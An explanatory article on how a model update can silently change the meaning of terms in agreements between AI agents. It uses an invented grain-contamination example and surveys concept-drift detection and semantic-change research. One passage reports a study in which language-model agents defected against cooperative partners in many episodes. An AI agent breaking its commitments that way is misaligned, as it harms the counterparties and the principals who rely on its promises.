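# Agreed Terms Between AI Agents After a Model Update

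## What an agreed term is and how a model update can change it

An agreed term is a word or phrase in an agreement whose application determines a duty, right or payment. If a grain supplier agrees to quarantine every "contaminated" batch, then "contaminated" is an agreed term. Someone has to decide whether it applies to each batch, and the decision affects the supplier's costs and the buyer's safety. That decision may now be made by an AI agent, a program that pursues a task for a person or firm, often using a large language model to choose its words and actions. A model update is any retraining, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) or replacement of the model that a party uses to apply the agreed term. An update can change which batches the agent treats as contaminated even when the wording of the agreement stays the same.

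*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes ContractSim, a simulated test of such agreements in which a customer's agent and a supplier's agent negotiate a catering contract in ordinary language, then perform it under changing prices, spoilage and lost deliveries. The paper models a contract as a constraint, a function that returns 1 if the whole history of performance satisfies the contract and 0 if it does not. The two agents comply if their joint behavior satisfies the constraint with probability at least 1 − ε, for some small ε. Someone must decide what the words of an English contract cover before turning it into such a function.

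*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) introduces CT-Bench, a board game in which two agents cross a grid and often need each other's coloured chips to do it. In one version, a judge model turns their deal into a structured list of tiles, and program code carries out each transfer. In another, the deal stays in ordinary language, and at every turn the judge model rereads the entire negotiation and rules on whether the proposed move falls under it. In practice, the judge's rulings determine the scope of this second kind of contract. Wyse and colleagues used the same judge model in all their experiments, so they did not test what would happen if someone replaced the judge halfway through a game, but nothing in the written deal would keep its scope from changing. Writing the deal as code only partly solves this problem, because although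 the coordinates of a tile need no interpretation, a program of the form "if contaminated, then quarantine" still has to call a model to decide whether something is contaminated.

### World models, ontologies, extensions and intensions

To sort batches, an agent needs some internal account of what batches are like. This is usually called a world model, a term with no settled definition. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of the physical world and try out actions in them before acting. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) gives a narrow core definition, in which a world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) prefers a broader one, a learned representation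 of some aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. The broad definition suits agreed terms better, because calling a batch contaminated is a judgment about its present state and need not involve a prediction. Zhu also suggests that language models, though trained largely to predict text, may acquire implicit representations of the world from the events and consequences the text describes. If so, an agent can have a world model that no engineer wrote down.

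An ontology is the set of objects, properties and categories that a world model uses to describe things. In computing, the word also means a formal vocabulary, which Gruber (2009), in *Ontology*, defines as a set of classes, attributes and relationships for modeling a domain. Designers of multi-agent systems have used such vocabularies to give agents a common language. *Fetch.ai* (2025), which describes one architecture for these systems, treats shared meaning as a core problem of agent communication and gives the example of a trading vocabulary that defines "Product", "Price" and "Customer".

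Gruber also points out that an agent can commit to a shared vocabulary without using it internally, as long as its statements are consistent with the definitions. Two agents with quite different internal ontologies can therefore commit to the same formal vocabulary, and either can later replace its internal ontology without changing the shared vocabulary. The definitions rule out some statements, but they don't by themselves determine whether a particular sack of grain belongs in the class.

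A model update can change two things about a term, which logicians call its extension and its intension. The extension is the set of cases the term applies to, and the intension is the rule or description used to apply it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* gives the standard example: "the morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but under different descriptions. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap made the distinction precise by treating an intension as a function that assigns an extension to every possible state of the world. "Human" and "featherless biped" apply to the same creatures in the actual world, but they differ in intension because they would apply to different creatures in some other possible states.

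Carnap's version matters in practice for agreed terms because two models may give the same verdict on every batch tested so far and still follow different rules. They will then disagree on the first batch of an unfamiliar kind. Matching extensions on a sample are evidence of a shared intension, but fairly weak evidence if the sample is narrow.

### An invented example: the contaminated batches

In a hypothetical case, a supplier's agent promises a buyer's agent to quarantine every "contaminated" batch of grain. At signing, the parties run 1,000 test batches through both sides' models, and each model labels the same 60 contaminated. Some months later, the supplier updates its model. The new model labels 45 of the same 1,000 batches contaminated, including 40 of the original 60.

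| Supplier's model | After: contaminated | After: not contaminated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: contaminated | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Before: not contaminated | 5 | 935 | 940 |
| Total | 45 | 955 | 1,000 |

After the update, the term no longer applies to 20 of the original 60 batches, and it now applies to five others. A third of the batches covered by the promise therefore no longer go into quarantine. An engineer who looked only at overall agreement between the two models would see 97.5%, since 25 of 1,000 verdicts changed, and would probably approve the update. Comparing totals also understates the loss, because the five added batches make it look like a quarter (from 60 to 45) instead of a third.

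The 2.5% is much smaller than a third because the term originally covered only 6% of batches, and the gap widens as the category gets rarer. If b is the share of all cases that the term originally covered, l is the fraction of those that the update dropped, and g is the number of newly added cases as a fraction of the original number, then the share of changed verdicts is b(l + g), here 0.06 × (20/60 + 5/60) = 0.025. If the new model had stopped labelling anything contaminated, it would still have agreed with the old one on 94% of batches. For a term that covers six cases in a thousand, the same total loss would leave 99.4% agreement. The heaviest duties in an agreement often depend on rare events, such as a security breach or a dangerous defect, so overall agreement between the models is a poor measure for the terms that matter most.

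In the framework of Sajja and colleagues, the update leaves the text of the contract the same but changes the function that checks performance. Suppose that future batches resemble the test set and are independent of one another. Each then has a 2% chance of being one that the old model would have quarantined and the new model lets through. Over 100 batches, an agent that faithfully follows the new model has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, chance of breaking the old duty at least once.

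These results don't show that the new model is worse. The 20 released batches may be harmless, and the old model may have been overcautious about them. If the contract sets a standard outside both models, such as a laboratory limit, there is a good argument that the supplier's duty stayed the same and the update changed only its skill at recognising contaminated grain. If the contract just says "contaminated" and leaves the parties' models to apply the word, the update has changed the duty the supplier performs from day to day. The numbers don't show whether it has also changed the duty that binds the supplier.

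### How a category can change under the same word

Bodies that maintain official classifications have long had to describe such changes, and their distinctions apply fairly well to agreed terms between agents. The Croatian Bureau of Statistics' *What is a classification version?* counts a classification as a new version if the borders between its categories have moved, so that the same unit may belong in a different category than before. New titles and explanatory notes do not make a new version. *Generic Statistical Information Model* (Assoumou Ndong, 2023) similarly distinguishes "real" change, which alters what a category contains whether or not its name changes, from "virtual" change, which alters only the name or code.

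His examples come from the fifth revision of ISIC, the United Nations' classification of economic activities. "Construction of buildings" became "Construction of residential and non-residential buildings" with no change in scope. The activities in class 4764 moved to 4763, and those previously in 4763 moved to 4762, so a contract that cited "class 4763" without naming a revision would now cover a different trade. Comparing the wording therefore does not reliably show whether the meaning has changed. An agreed term can change in four ways while its wording stays the same, and each can be illustrated with an invented example from the grain agreement.

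The simplest change is that a boundary moves. Suppose the old model labelled grain contaminated when a mould toxin exceeded about 8 units, and the new one does so above 10. Batches between the two values leave the category, and the rest keep their labels. In ISIC, conversion of video to streaming formats moved in this way from data processing to an existing class for post-production. A higher threshold could explain the 20 batches removed in the table above but not the 5 added, so something else must also have changed.

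A category can also split. The new model might label grain with chemical residues "contaminated" and mouldy grain "spoiled", where the old category covered both. If the supplier's agent only matches the word in the agreement to the label in its model, it will send mouldy batches to the buyer. Assoumou Ndong distinguishes two kinds of split. In a breakdown, the old category ends and its content moves to several new ones, as when "Creative, arts and entertainment activities" was replaced by seven classes. In a split-off, the old category remains but covers less, as when "Manufacture of other food products" kept its title but lost coffee and tea to a new class. A split-off is more dangerous for an agreement because the old label is still there, so nobody is forced to ask where the missing content went.

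When two categories merge, the duty may grow. Suppose the old model had separate categories for contaminated grain and grain with broken kernels, and the new model puts both in one category, "defective". An agent that now reads "contaminated" as "defective" will also quarantine grain that is broken but safe, at the supplier's expense. A similar merger in ISIC combined "Web portals" with a residual class of information services.

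Finally, a category can disappear. The new model might rate each batch only by the illness it would cause in a given use, so that the same batch is safe for making fuel and unsafe for making flour. The model would then have no category of batches, independent of use, that corresponds to "contaminated". De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis when a single agent's own goal depends on the lost category. Assoumou Ndong found no outright deletions between the fourth and fifth revisions of ISIC and expects them to be rare, because a well-developed classification has to have a place for every activity. That reason doesn't apply to learned models, because no committee requires them to keep a place for the old cases.

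Lists of such changes vary in detail. *Linking of classifications by linear mappings*, a paper from the Swiss Federal Statistical Office, starts from births, deaths, splits and fusions of categories. In these terms, a moved boundary can be described as a split followed by a fusion. A new category affects an existing agreement only when it takes cases from an agreed term, which amounts to a split. Changes can also combine. In the invented table, a split that removed mouldy grain, combined with a slightly lower threshold for chemical residues, could produce the 20 departures and 5 arrivals.

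### Misunderstandings and amendments

Two agents can disagree about what a word means even without an update. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy agent that instructs another agent to "flag high-risk cases". The policy agent applies "high-risk" to any concern, while the other applies it only to severe ones, so they have disagreed since the first message. The paper treats separately the case where two agents applied a term alike when tested but no longer do after an update or a change of context. It proposes certifying terms by testing both agents on shared cases, and repeating the test. The grain agreement is an example of the second case, because both models picked out the same 60 batches at signing.

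A text can also be defective from the start even though everyone reads it alike. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but does not require their dates and destinations to match. An agent could satisfy every clause and deliver a useless trip. Better drafting would have fixed that contract at signing, but it would not necessarily have protected the grain buyer, whose wording worked as intended until the supplier changed its model.

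An open amendment also differs from a silent update in that both parties know of the change and consent to it, while after a silent update neither has consented and possibly neither knows. Suppose the supplier had proposed to the buyer that from March "contaminated" should cover only the 45 batches and others like them, and the buyer had accepted, perhaps for a lower price. The duty would have shrunk by just as much, but with the agreement of both parties.

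A misunderstanding is harder to distinguish from a later change in meaning than these cases suggest. If the two models agreed on the 1,000 test batches while following different rules, the parties had different intensions from the beginning, and the update may only have exposed the difference. A fall in quarantines also doesn't prove that any meaning has changed, since the supplier's agent may be breaking its promise. In ContractSim, Sajja and colleagues found that language-model agents defected against cooperative partners in 16 to 90% of episodes.

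A buyer who notices fewer quarantines therefore has to ask first what kind of change has occurred, and then which other terms are likely to have shifted. The parties need a record of how each applied the term at signing, a way to test it again, and some idea of how much real updates usually change judgments. They also need to know whether the old term can be translated into the new model's categories and whether it still refers to the same thing. They must decide whether the meaning at signing or the meaning at the time of application governs, a choice familiar from treaties, statutes and constitutions, and whether a party that favours the new reading does so in good faith or out of self-interest. They can then work out how to redefine the term by an agreed procedure, track versions of the vocabulary, and draft an agreement that will survive the next update.

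## Identifying what kind of change has occurred

If a buyer sees fewer batches going into quarantine, the cause may be a cleaner harvest, a new legal limit, a changed model or a supplier that has stopped keeping its promise. Machine-learning researchers call the first two concept drift, a change over time in the joint distribution P(X, Y), which gives the probability of meeting a case with description X and correct label Y. For a batch of grain, X might be its moisture, colour and toxin reading. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) defines a drift as a change in P(X, Y) between two points in a stream of cases.

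Since P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X), a change in P(X, Y) can come from either factor. In virtual drift, P(X) changes. For example, a wet summer brings in more mouldy grain, but the line between contaminated and clean grain stays the same. In real drift, P(Y | X) changes. If the agreement ties "contaminated" to the legal limit for a mould toxin, and the regulator lowers that limit from 8 units to 5, a sack with 6 units goes from clean to contaminated without any change in its contents. Real drift can also happen when the public gradually starts using a word more broadly.

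Virtual drift can still make a model worse. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this happens. In "zoom-in" drift, many new cases fall in a region where the model had seen few examples and learned only a rough boundary, as when a damp year produces many batches close to the toxin limit. In "expansionary" drift, cases come from a region the model has never seen, such as a crop the supplier did not sell before.

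The terms for different kinds of drift are not standard. Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022), in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, found that researchers use several names for the same kind of drift and the same name for different kinds. A contract clause that mentions "drift" without defining it would therefore be ambiguous.

Researchers also classify drift by its timing. The usual categories describe changes in the world, but they fit changes in a party's model quite well, as these invented examples illustrate.

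| Timing | A change in the world | A change in the supplier's model |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | A new toxin limit takes effect on 1 July | The supplier replaces the model overnight |
| Gradual (old and new coexist for a while) | Testing stations adopt a new protocol one by one | The supplier sends a growing share of batches to the new model |
| Incremental (a series of small steps) | Inspectors become slightly stricter every month | The supplier fine-tunes the model every week |
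| Recurring | Mould returns every autumn | The supplier goes back to an earlier version |

### When the standard stays and the model moves

Cossu and colleagues define concept drift as "the need for a change in the learned model" that follows from a change in the process generating the data. On this view, the model should be updated when the world changes, which is sensible for a bank's fraud filter. In an agreement, however, the standard may stay the same while the model changes. If the contract sets the contamination threshold at 8 units and the supplier's new model reacts only above 10, P(Y | X) is the same as before, but the function the supplier uses to predict Y from X has changed. If an engineer "adapted to the drift" by treating the new model's verdicts as the correct labels, the monitoring would no longer detect the problem, and the contaminated grain would still go to the buyer.

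The closest machine-learning term is probably criterion drift. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (Lesort, Caccia and Rish, 2021) uses it for cases where the data stay the same but the learner's objective changes, for example its loss function (the quantity that training tries to minimise). Such drift comes from the algorithm's own choices, the paper notes, so the learner should always be aware of it. The supplier may well know about the drift too, but the buyer has no access to that information. The term is also too narrow for agreements, because more training data alone can change an updated model's verdicts while its objective stays the same.

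A change of ontology causes a deeper difficulty. In *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) assign a distribution to each moment in time and say that drift exists if two moments drawn at random have a nonzero probability of having different distributions. They show that this is equivalent to statistical dependence between the data and the time of observation. The definition requires all the distributions to lie on one data space. If the new model describes a batch only by the illness it would cause in each use, the old and new distributions lie on different spaces, and testing whether they are equal requires a map that translates one set of descriptions into the other. One can still give both models the same sacks and compare their verdicts, provided both return "contaminated" or "not contaminated".

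### How two detectors work

The Drift Detection Method (DDM), introduced in 2004, monitors a model's error rate as cases arrive one at a time. According to *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review of the field, it was the first algorithm with separate warning and drift levels. As Bayram and colleagues explain, such methods are based on the idea that a learner's error rate should fall as it sees more cases from an unchanging distribution. A marked rise therefore suggests that what it learned is out of date.

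After each case, the program compares the model's verdict with the correct label. It then updates the error rate p over the n cases so far and the standard deviation of that rate, s = √(p(1 − p)/n). It stores the values of p and s from when p + s was lowest as p₀ and s₀. When p + s reaches p₀ + 2s₀, the program issues a warning, and when it reaches p₀ + 3s₀, it declares a drift. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives the same two thresholds for RDDM, a revision of DDM that discards old samples. *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026) describes a system that starts collecting data for a possible update at the warning level and replaces the model at the drift level. For an agreement, immediate replacement would usually be wrong, since the parties should first find out what has changed.

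Suppose a laboratory checks every batch in the grain example and the old model errs on 2% of them. After 1,000 batches, s₀ is about 0.44 percentage points, so the warning level is about 2.9% and the drift level about 3.3%. The supplier then updates the model, which changes the verdict on 2.5% of batches. If all these changes are new mistakes, the error rate rises to 4.5%, but p climbs slowly because it averages over the whole history. If errors occur at the average rate, the warning comes after about 215 more batches and the drift alarm after about 570. By then, about 11 batches that the old model would have quarantined have gone to the buyer.

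A longer clean record makes the method slower to detect a change. *Recurring Concept Meta-learning for Evolving Data Streams* (2019) notes that DDM can become insensitive over long stable periods, because it averages errors since the last drift. With 10,000 earlier batches instead of 1,000, the drift alarm in the example would take about 1,260 batches to trigger. A supplier with a long history of good performance could therefore change its model with less chance of being detected early.

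*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced ADWIN, which avoids this by discarding old results. The program keeps a window of recent results, here a 1 for each error and a 0 for each correct verdict. When a new result arrives, it tries different ways of splitting the window into an older and a newer part and compares their averages. If the averages for any split differ by more than a threshold, it drops the older part and signals a drift. Otherwise, the window grows. Bifet and Gavaldà prove bounds on the rates of false positives and false negatives.

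In its simplest form, the threshold is ε = √(ln(4n/δ)/(2m)), where n is the length of the window, δ is the accepted risk of a false alarm, and 1/m = 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ for an older part of n₁ results and a newer part of n₂. This form is conservative because it assumes the largest possible variance for an error rate. With δ = 0.002, detecting a rise of 2.5 percentage points takes about 30,000 batches on each side of the update. Practical versions need fewer because they account for the smaller variance of rare errors.

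The buyer can use a much smaller sample if it checks only the batches that the old model calls contaminated. Among those, disagreement between the old and new models rises from zero to a third, so by the same formula the buyer needs only about 120 of them before the update and 120 after. Since the old model calls 6% of batches contaminated, that means running about 2,000 batches in each period. The buyer would miss the few batches that the update newly labels contaminated, but those don't endanger it.

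### What the detectors need, and how well they do

Both methods require prompt, correct labels. A program can find virtual drift from the descriptions alone by comparing recent batches with earlier ones. Detecting real drift usually requires labelled cases, since the descriptions may not change. In the grain agreement, labelling a batch means testing it in a laboratory. If the parties test only quarantined batches, they will never find out about the 20 released batches.

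Bayram and colleagues warn that detectors that work without labels, monitoring only the distribution of cases, can raise false alarms because many changes in the mix of cases don't hurt the model. But Hinder and colleagues argue that the link between a model's errors and real drift is loose and depends heavily on the type of model, so error-based detectors are unsuitable for monitoring drift in general.

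Cerqueira and colleagues tested 14 detectors on seven real datasets. They shuffled each dataset to remove any existing drift, introduced one change at a random point, and repeated this 50 times for each kind of change. A "label swap" gave every later case of one class the label of another class without changing its description, which is a clear example of real drift. A "feature permutation" scrambled the descriptions and left the labels alone. An alarm counted as correct only if it came within a set number of cases after the change, from 500 to 2,500 depending on the dataset. The table gives F1 scores for sudden changes. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that were correct) and recall (the share of drifts found), and a perfect score is 1.

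| Detector | What it monitors | Label swap | Feature permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | Errors | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| STEPD | Errors | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| ADWIN | Errors | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| GMA | Errors | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| DDM | Errors | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| ABCD(X) | Descriptions only | 0.00 | 0.98 |

ABCD(X) was almost perfect on scrambled descriptions but found none of the label swaps, so a party relying on it would miss any change in a term's meaning if the grain looked the same. GMA found nearly every drift, but only 5 to 8% of its alarms were correct, and a buyer that halted deliveries at each alarm would soon start ignoring them. Most detectors did worse when the change was gradual.

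These scores may understate how well the detectors would work for agreements. The model in the benchmark kept learning after every case, so its errors faded, whereas a model that stays fixed between updates keeps making the same mistakes. The detectors also had to find when the change happened, which is already known if the supplier announces its updates. However, Cerqueira and colleagues assumed that correct labels arrive immediately, which is rarely true of laboratory tests. Scores also varied considerably with the choice of model. On one dataset of electricity prices, SEED scored 0.54 for label swaps with the decision tree used in the main experiments and 0.82 with an ensemble of models.

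### Causes behind the statistics

An alarm gives little information about the cause of a drift, and classifying the drift as virtual or real narrows the cause down only roughly. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) starts from a structural causal model, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and some random noise, and classifies drifts by which part of the model changed. In an invented grain example, rain affects moisture, moisture affects the toxin level, and the toxin level determines whether a batch is contaminated.

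Exogenous drift is a change in something that enters from outside, such as rainfall. Endogenous drift is a change in one of the links, as when a fungicide makes damp grain produce less toxin. If the changed link is the last one, from toxin level to "contaminated", Barboza and colleagues call it target drift. Structural drift adds or removes a link, as when a new rule makes storage time count too. Confounder drift is a change in a common cause of a feature and the label. For example, if badly ventilated silos both discolour grain and raise its toxin level, then as farmers replace them, discoloured batches will be less likely to be contaminated, because a larger share of the remaining discolouration will have harmless causes.

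All of these except exogenous drift count as real drift in the classical scheme, since they can change P(Y | X) for the features a model uses. But replacing silos can cause real drift without changing what "contaminated" means, so real drift is weak evidence that the standard has changed. Barboza and colleagues prove that when an earlier link changes and the last one doesn't, the distribution of the label given all its direct causes stays the same. This is a reason for the grain agreement to record toxin levels along with verdicts, because the relation between the two holds through changes that would make a rule based on colour unreliable.

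Their simulations also showed that target drift can be hard to detect from accuracy. When the features included effects of the label, a change in the target rule sometimes barely reduced accuracy, apparently because the model could infer the label from those effects. The supplier's model might do this too if its inputs included whether a batch was later sold as fuel. Barboza and colleagues caution that although different causes leave different statistical traces, observation alone may not identify the cause, especially when a confounder is unobserved.

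### Crossing the models and the cases

Unlike someone who monitors the weather or a market, parties to an agreement can rerun the model, which is one of the things that may have changed. If the supplier has kept the old model and both sides have kept the old cases, they can diagnose the change in five steps.

1. Run the old model on the old cases again. If it doesn't reproduce its recorded verdicts, something besides the update is at work, such as randomness in the model's output or a new way of preparing its inputs.
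2. Run the new model on the old cases. The cases are the same, so any difference comes from the model.
3. Run the old model on the new cases. The model is the same, so a different share of "contaminated" verdicts comes from the cases.
4. Compare the new model's verdicts on the new cases with what the supplier actually quarantined.
5. Send the batches on which the models disagree to the outside standard, if the agreement has one, and retest stored samples of old batches.

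In their experiments, Barboza and colleagues do something close to the second step. They train a fresh model on each stretch of data and compare its predictions with the first model's on a fixed reference set. However, they do this to detect a change in the data, whereas here the model itself may have changed.

In the running example, suppose the supplier has handled another 1,000 batches since the update and quarantined only 30, half as many as at signing. Rerunning both models gives these invented counts of "contaminated" verdicts.

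| | Old 1,000 batches | New 1,000 batches |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60 | 40 |
| New model | 45 | 30 |

The new model's 30 verdicts match the 30 quarantines, so on these figures the supplier is not ignoring its own model. The top row suggests a cleaner harvest, and each column shows the effect of the update. The total fall of 30 has no single correct split between the two. The harvest accounts for 20 and the update for 10 if the harvests are compared using the old model, but each accounts for 15 if they are compared using the new one. The splits differ because the update removes a proportion of the contaminated batches from the count, so it removes fewer when the harvest is cleaner. The right-hand column matters more for the duty, because it concerns the grain the buyer was due to receive.

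As with the signing batches, the net figure combines cases dropped and cases added. Suppose the new model drops 13 of the 40 and adds 3 others. It has then dropped about a third of the term's old cases in both sets, which suggests the same change of rule in each. The evidence for the cleaner harvest is weaker. A fall from 60 to 40 between two samples of 1,000 is only about two standard errors and could be due to chance, whereas the two models judged the same batches.

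If all four counts were instead near 60 and the supplier had still quarantined only 30, the buyer should look at the supplier's conduct. If the models agreed on every old batch and differed only on a new crop, they may have followed different rules all along. If the new model had no "contaminated" category, the bottom row would stay empty until someone supplied a translation map.

The fifth step gives the parties information that the table cannot. If the laboratory finds that the released batches are above the limit that applied at signing, the new model is missing contaminated grain. If it finds that they are below that limit, the old model was overcautious. If the laboratory now gives a different verdict on the same stored sample, perhaps because the regulator has lowered the limit, the standard has changed too, which the parties could not have learned by comparing the two models.

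## Estimating which terms are likely to shift

Rerunning old models and retesting stored grain can explain a past change, but before signing, a drafter needs to predict future ones. Definitions and test cases cost money, so the drafter would ideally rank the terms by how likely each is to shift and focus on those at the top. Suppose the invented grain agreement also requires the supplier to deliver "sound" grain within ten "days" and test it for "fumonisin", a toxin that some moulds produce. "Fumonisin" is rare and technical, "day" is common, and "sound" has many senses. Linguists have proposed two laws that would rank such words, but researchers dispute the first and have little evidence for the second.

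### Comparing a word with its own past

Both laws come from work with word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers, often a few hundred, that a program computes from the words found near a given word. Words that appear near similar words get vectors that point in similar directions. In *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016) computed separate vectors for each decade of six large collections of text in English, French, German and Chinese, most of them covering about 200 years.

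A word's vector from the 1900s can't be compared directly with its vector from the 1990s, because two training runs can produce the same arrangement of words turned in different directions. Hamilton and colleagues therefore rotate the whole vocabulary of one decade to fit the next as closely as possible. They put the two decades' vectors in matrices W₁ and W₂, with a column for each word, and choose the matrix Q that minimises ‖QW₁ − W₂‖ subject to QᵀQ = I. This condition lets Q turn or reflect the vectors but not stretch them, so the angles between words of the same decade stay the same. They then measure the change in a word as the cosine distance between its two vectors, 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between them after the rotation.

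The method does find real changes. Using word2vec, a common way of computing vectors, it got the direction of every known shift right in a test on the largest English collection. Hamilton and colleagues judged that seven of the ten words that moved furthest in English fiction between the 1900s and the 1990s had genuinely shifted, including "wanting", whose meaning changed from "lacking" to "desiring". "Romance" was also among the ten, because some scanned book covers carried advertisements.

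However, the words used around a term can change while its meaning stays the same. "Male" now appears in discussions of gender equality, but its meaning hasn't changed. A bigger problem for agreements is when a term's meaning changes but the words around it don't. In the invented case where the toxin threshold for "contaminated" rises from 8 units to 10, people would still use the word near "grain" and "mould", so its vector would hardly change. The method is better at finding new senses than changes in the boundary of an existing sense, though these can alter a duty just as much.

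### The laws of conformity and innovation

To find out which words change fastest, Hamilton and colleagues fitted a regression with one data point for each word and each pair of consecutive decades:

y = a log f + b log d + c + z + ε

Here y is the logarithm of the cosine distance the word moved, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The word's frequency is f, and d measures how many senses it has. The term c allows for decades in which all words moved more, z allows for words that always move more than others, and ε is random error.

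The estimates of a ranged from −1.24 to −0.30 across languages and collections, so frequent words changed more slowly. The paper calls this the law of conformity. The estimates of b ranged from 0.08 to 0.53, so words with more senses changed faster at a given frequency, which it calls the law of innovation. Hamilton and colleagues combine the two by stating that the rate of change is proportional to f^a × d^b. But they rescaled y before fitting, so the true powers are a and b multiplied by the standard deviation of the log distances. The published exponents can help rank words, but they don't predict how far a particular word will move.

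The regression also measures a word's number of senses indirectly. It uses the diversity of the word's contexts, because dictionaries disagree about how many senses a word has. "Postage" scores low because the words around it, such as "mail" and "letter", also occur with one another. "Yet", "even" and "also" score among the highest, although few drafters would worry about them. Frequent words tend to have more diverse contexts (the correlations lie between 0.45 and 0.8), so the two laws often make opposite predictions about the same word. "Day" should be stable because it is common, but its diverse contexts should make it more likely to shift. A regression can separate these effects, but a drafter can't tell them apart by looking at the word.

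### The same pattern in shuffled text

One reason to doubt the first law is that rare words will seem to change more from decade to decade even if their meanings stay the same, because a program has fewer contexts to learn them from. If one word occurs 500 times in a decade and another occurs 50,000 times, the program has a hundred times as many contexts for the second word, and the random error in that word's co-occurrence rates is about a tenth as large.

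Dubossarsky, Weinshall and Grossman (2017) tested the claim that rare words change faster. According to *Word Embeddings*, Rettenmeier's 2020 master's thesis on the instability of word vectors, they split a historical collection at random into batches and treated the batches as decades. No word could have changed between batches, yet rare words still appeared to change faster. The share of variation that frequency explained was only 8% higher in the real decades than in the random ones. They concluded that the effect might be real but was much smaller than claimed. Adding the number of senses a word has didn't significantly improve the explanation.

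Rettenmeier then tried to reduce the noise by training 32 sets of vectors for each decade of a collection of American English, then aligning and averaging them. He did the same for 20 random batches of the same text. The table gives the coefficient for frequency and the share of variation that frequency explains, for single runs and for averages of 32. GloVe and fastText are two other ways of computing vectors.

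| Method | Text | Coefficient, single run | Coefficient, average of 32 | Explained, single run | Explained, average of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | Real decades | −0.57 | −0.58 | 30% | 31% |
| word2vec | Random batches | −0.26 | +0.02 | 7% | 0% |
| GloVe | Real decades | −0.76 | −0.74 | 61% | 62% |
| GloVe | Random batches | −0.58 | −0.41 | 45% | 25% |
| fastText | Real decades | −0.53 | −0.75 | 20% | 35% |
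| fastText | Random batches | −0.35 | −0.29 | 11% | 8% |

With word2vec, averaging removes the false effect and leaves the real one, which is good evidence that frequent words did change more slowly in American English. The GloVe results are less clear because frequency still explains a quarter of the variation in text where nothing changed. Averaging can't explain all of the disagreement with Dubossarsky and colleagues, because single word2vec runs already show a gap of 23 percentage points instead of 8. Rettenmeier did not retest the law of innovation, so the negative result against it still stands.

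The noise in rare words that spoils a linguist's measurements may be part of the risk for the parties to an agreement. When a supplier trains a new model, it repeats the random part of training, so the new model could represent a rare term differently even though nobody has started using the word in a new way. However, these experiments used a single vector for each word, and Rettenmeier leaves open how unstable more recent language models are.

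### How well programs detect past shifts

Any such law depends on the tools that measure change, and those tools are hard to test. The most influential test is SemEval-2020 Task 1, a shared benchmark in English, German, Latin and Swedish. Given a list of words, a program has to decide which ones gained or lost a sense between two periods, and rank all of them by how much they changed. The right answers come from people who judged how closely related each word's uses were in pairs of sentences.

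*Evaluating the Evaluator* (Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the benchmark is too small and noisy to support many firm conclusions. The benchmark has 31 to 48 words per language, so accuracy scores have a worst-case margin of error of 14 to 18 percentage points. With the 37 English words, a measured correlation of 0.5 between a program's ranking and the human one is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.21 to 0.71. Rettenmeier's best model reached 0.36 on the English ranking. By the same method, its true correlation could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.61, so the model might be almost useless or fairly good.

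The data have faults too. Some of the sentences for the noun "land" contain the verb instead, as in "without landing". The benchmark lists the German word "Seminar" as unchanged, although Phan-Tat and colleagues found strong evidence that its meaning moved from a university department to a course. They also point out that the benchmark treats change as the gain, loss or redistribution of separate senses, which leaves out gradual shifts. The results of some competing programs had correlations above 0.8 with word frequency, so using one of them to test the law of conformity would partly mean correlating frequency with itself.

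The benchmark's organisers also picked words that dictionaries suggested might have changed, but most words in a contract probably won't change much. *Survey of Computational Approaches to Lexical Semantic Change Detection* (Tahmasebi, Borin and Jatowt, 2018) describes a study by Gulordava and Baroni of 10,000 mid-frequency English words. Only 1.6% had very different contexts in the late 1990s from those in the early 1960s. Suppose that 1.6% of terms really shift and that a program correctly judges 70% of both the shifted and the stable terms. Out of 1,000 terms, it would flag about 306, of which only 11 would have shifted, so a drafter who rewrote every flagged definition would waste nearly all the effort.

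### When the model and the text come from different years

Temporal misalignment is the loss of performance when a model's training text and its task come from different periods. It can result from changes in meaning, but also from new names, topics and events. *Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) compares two language models, one trained on text up to September 2017 and the other on an equal amount that included text from 2018 and 2019. It compares their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, on documents from those two years.

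The older model's perplexity was 6% higher on one news collection, 8% higher on scientific abstracts and 16% higher on a larger news collection, and the gap was wider for more recent test documents. Predictions of proper nouns and numbers deteriorated fastest, but common nouns contributed most to the overall trend because there are so many of them. Predictions deteriorated faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle topics. Larger models deteriorated in the same way.

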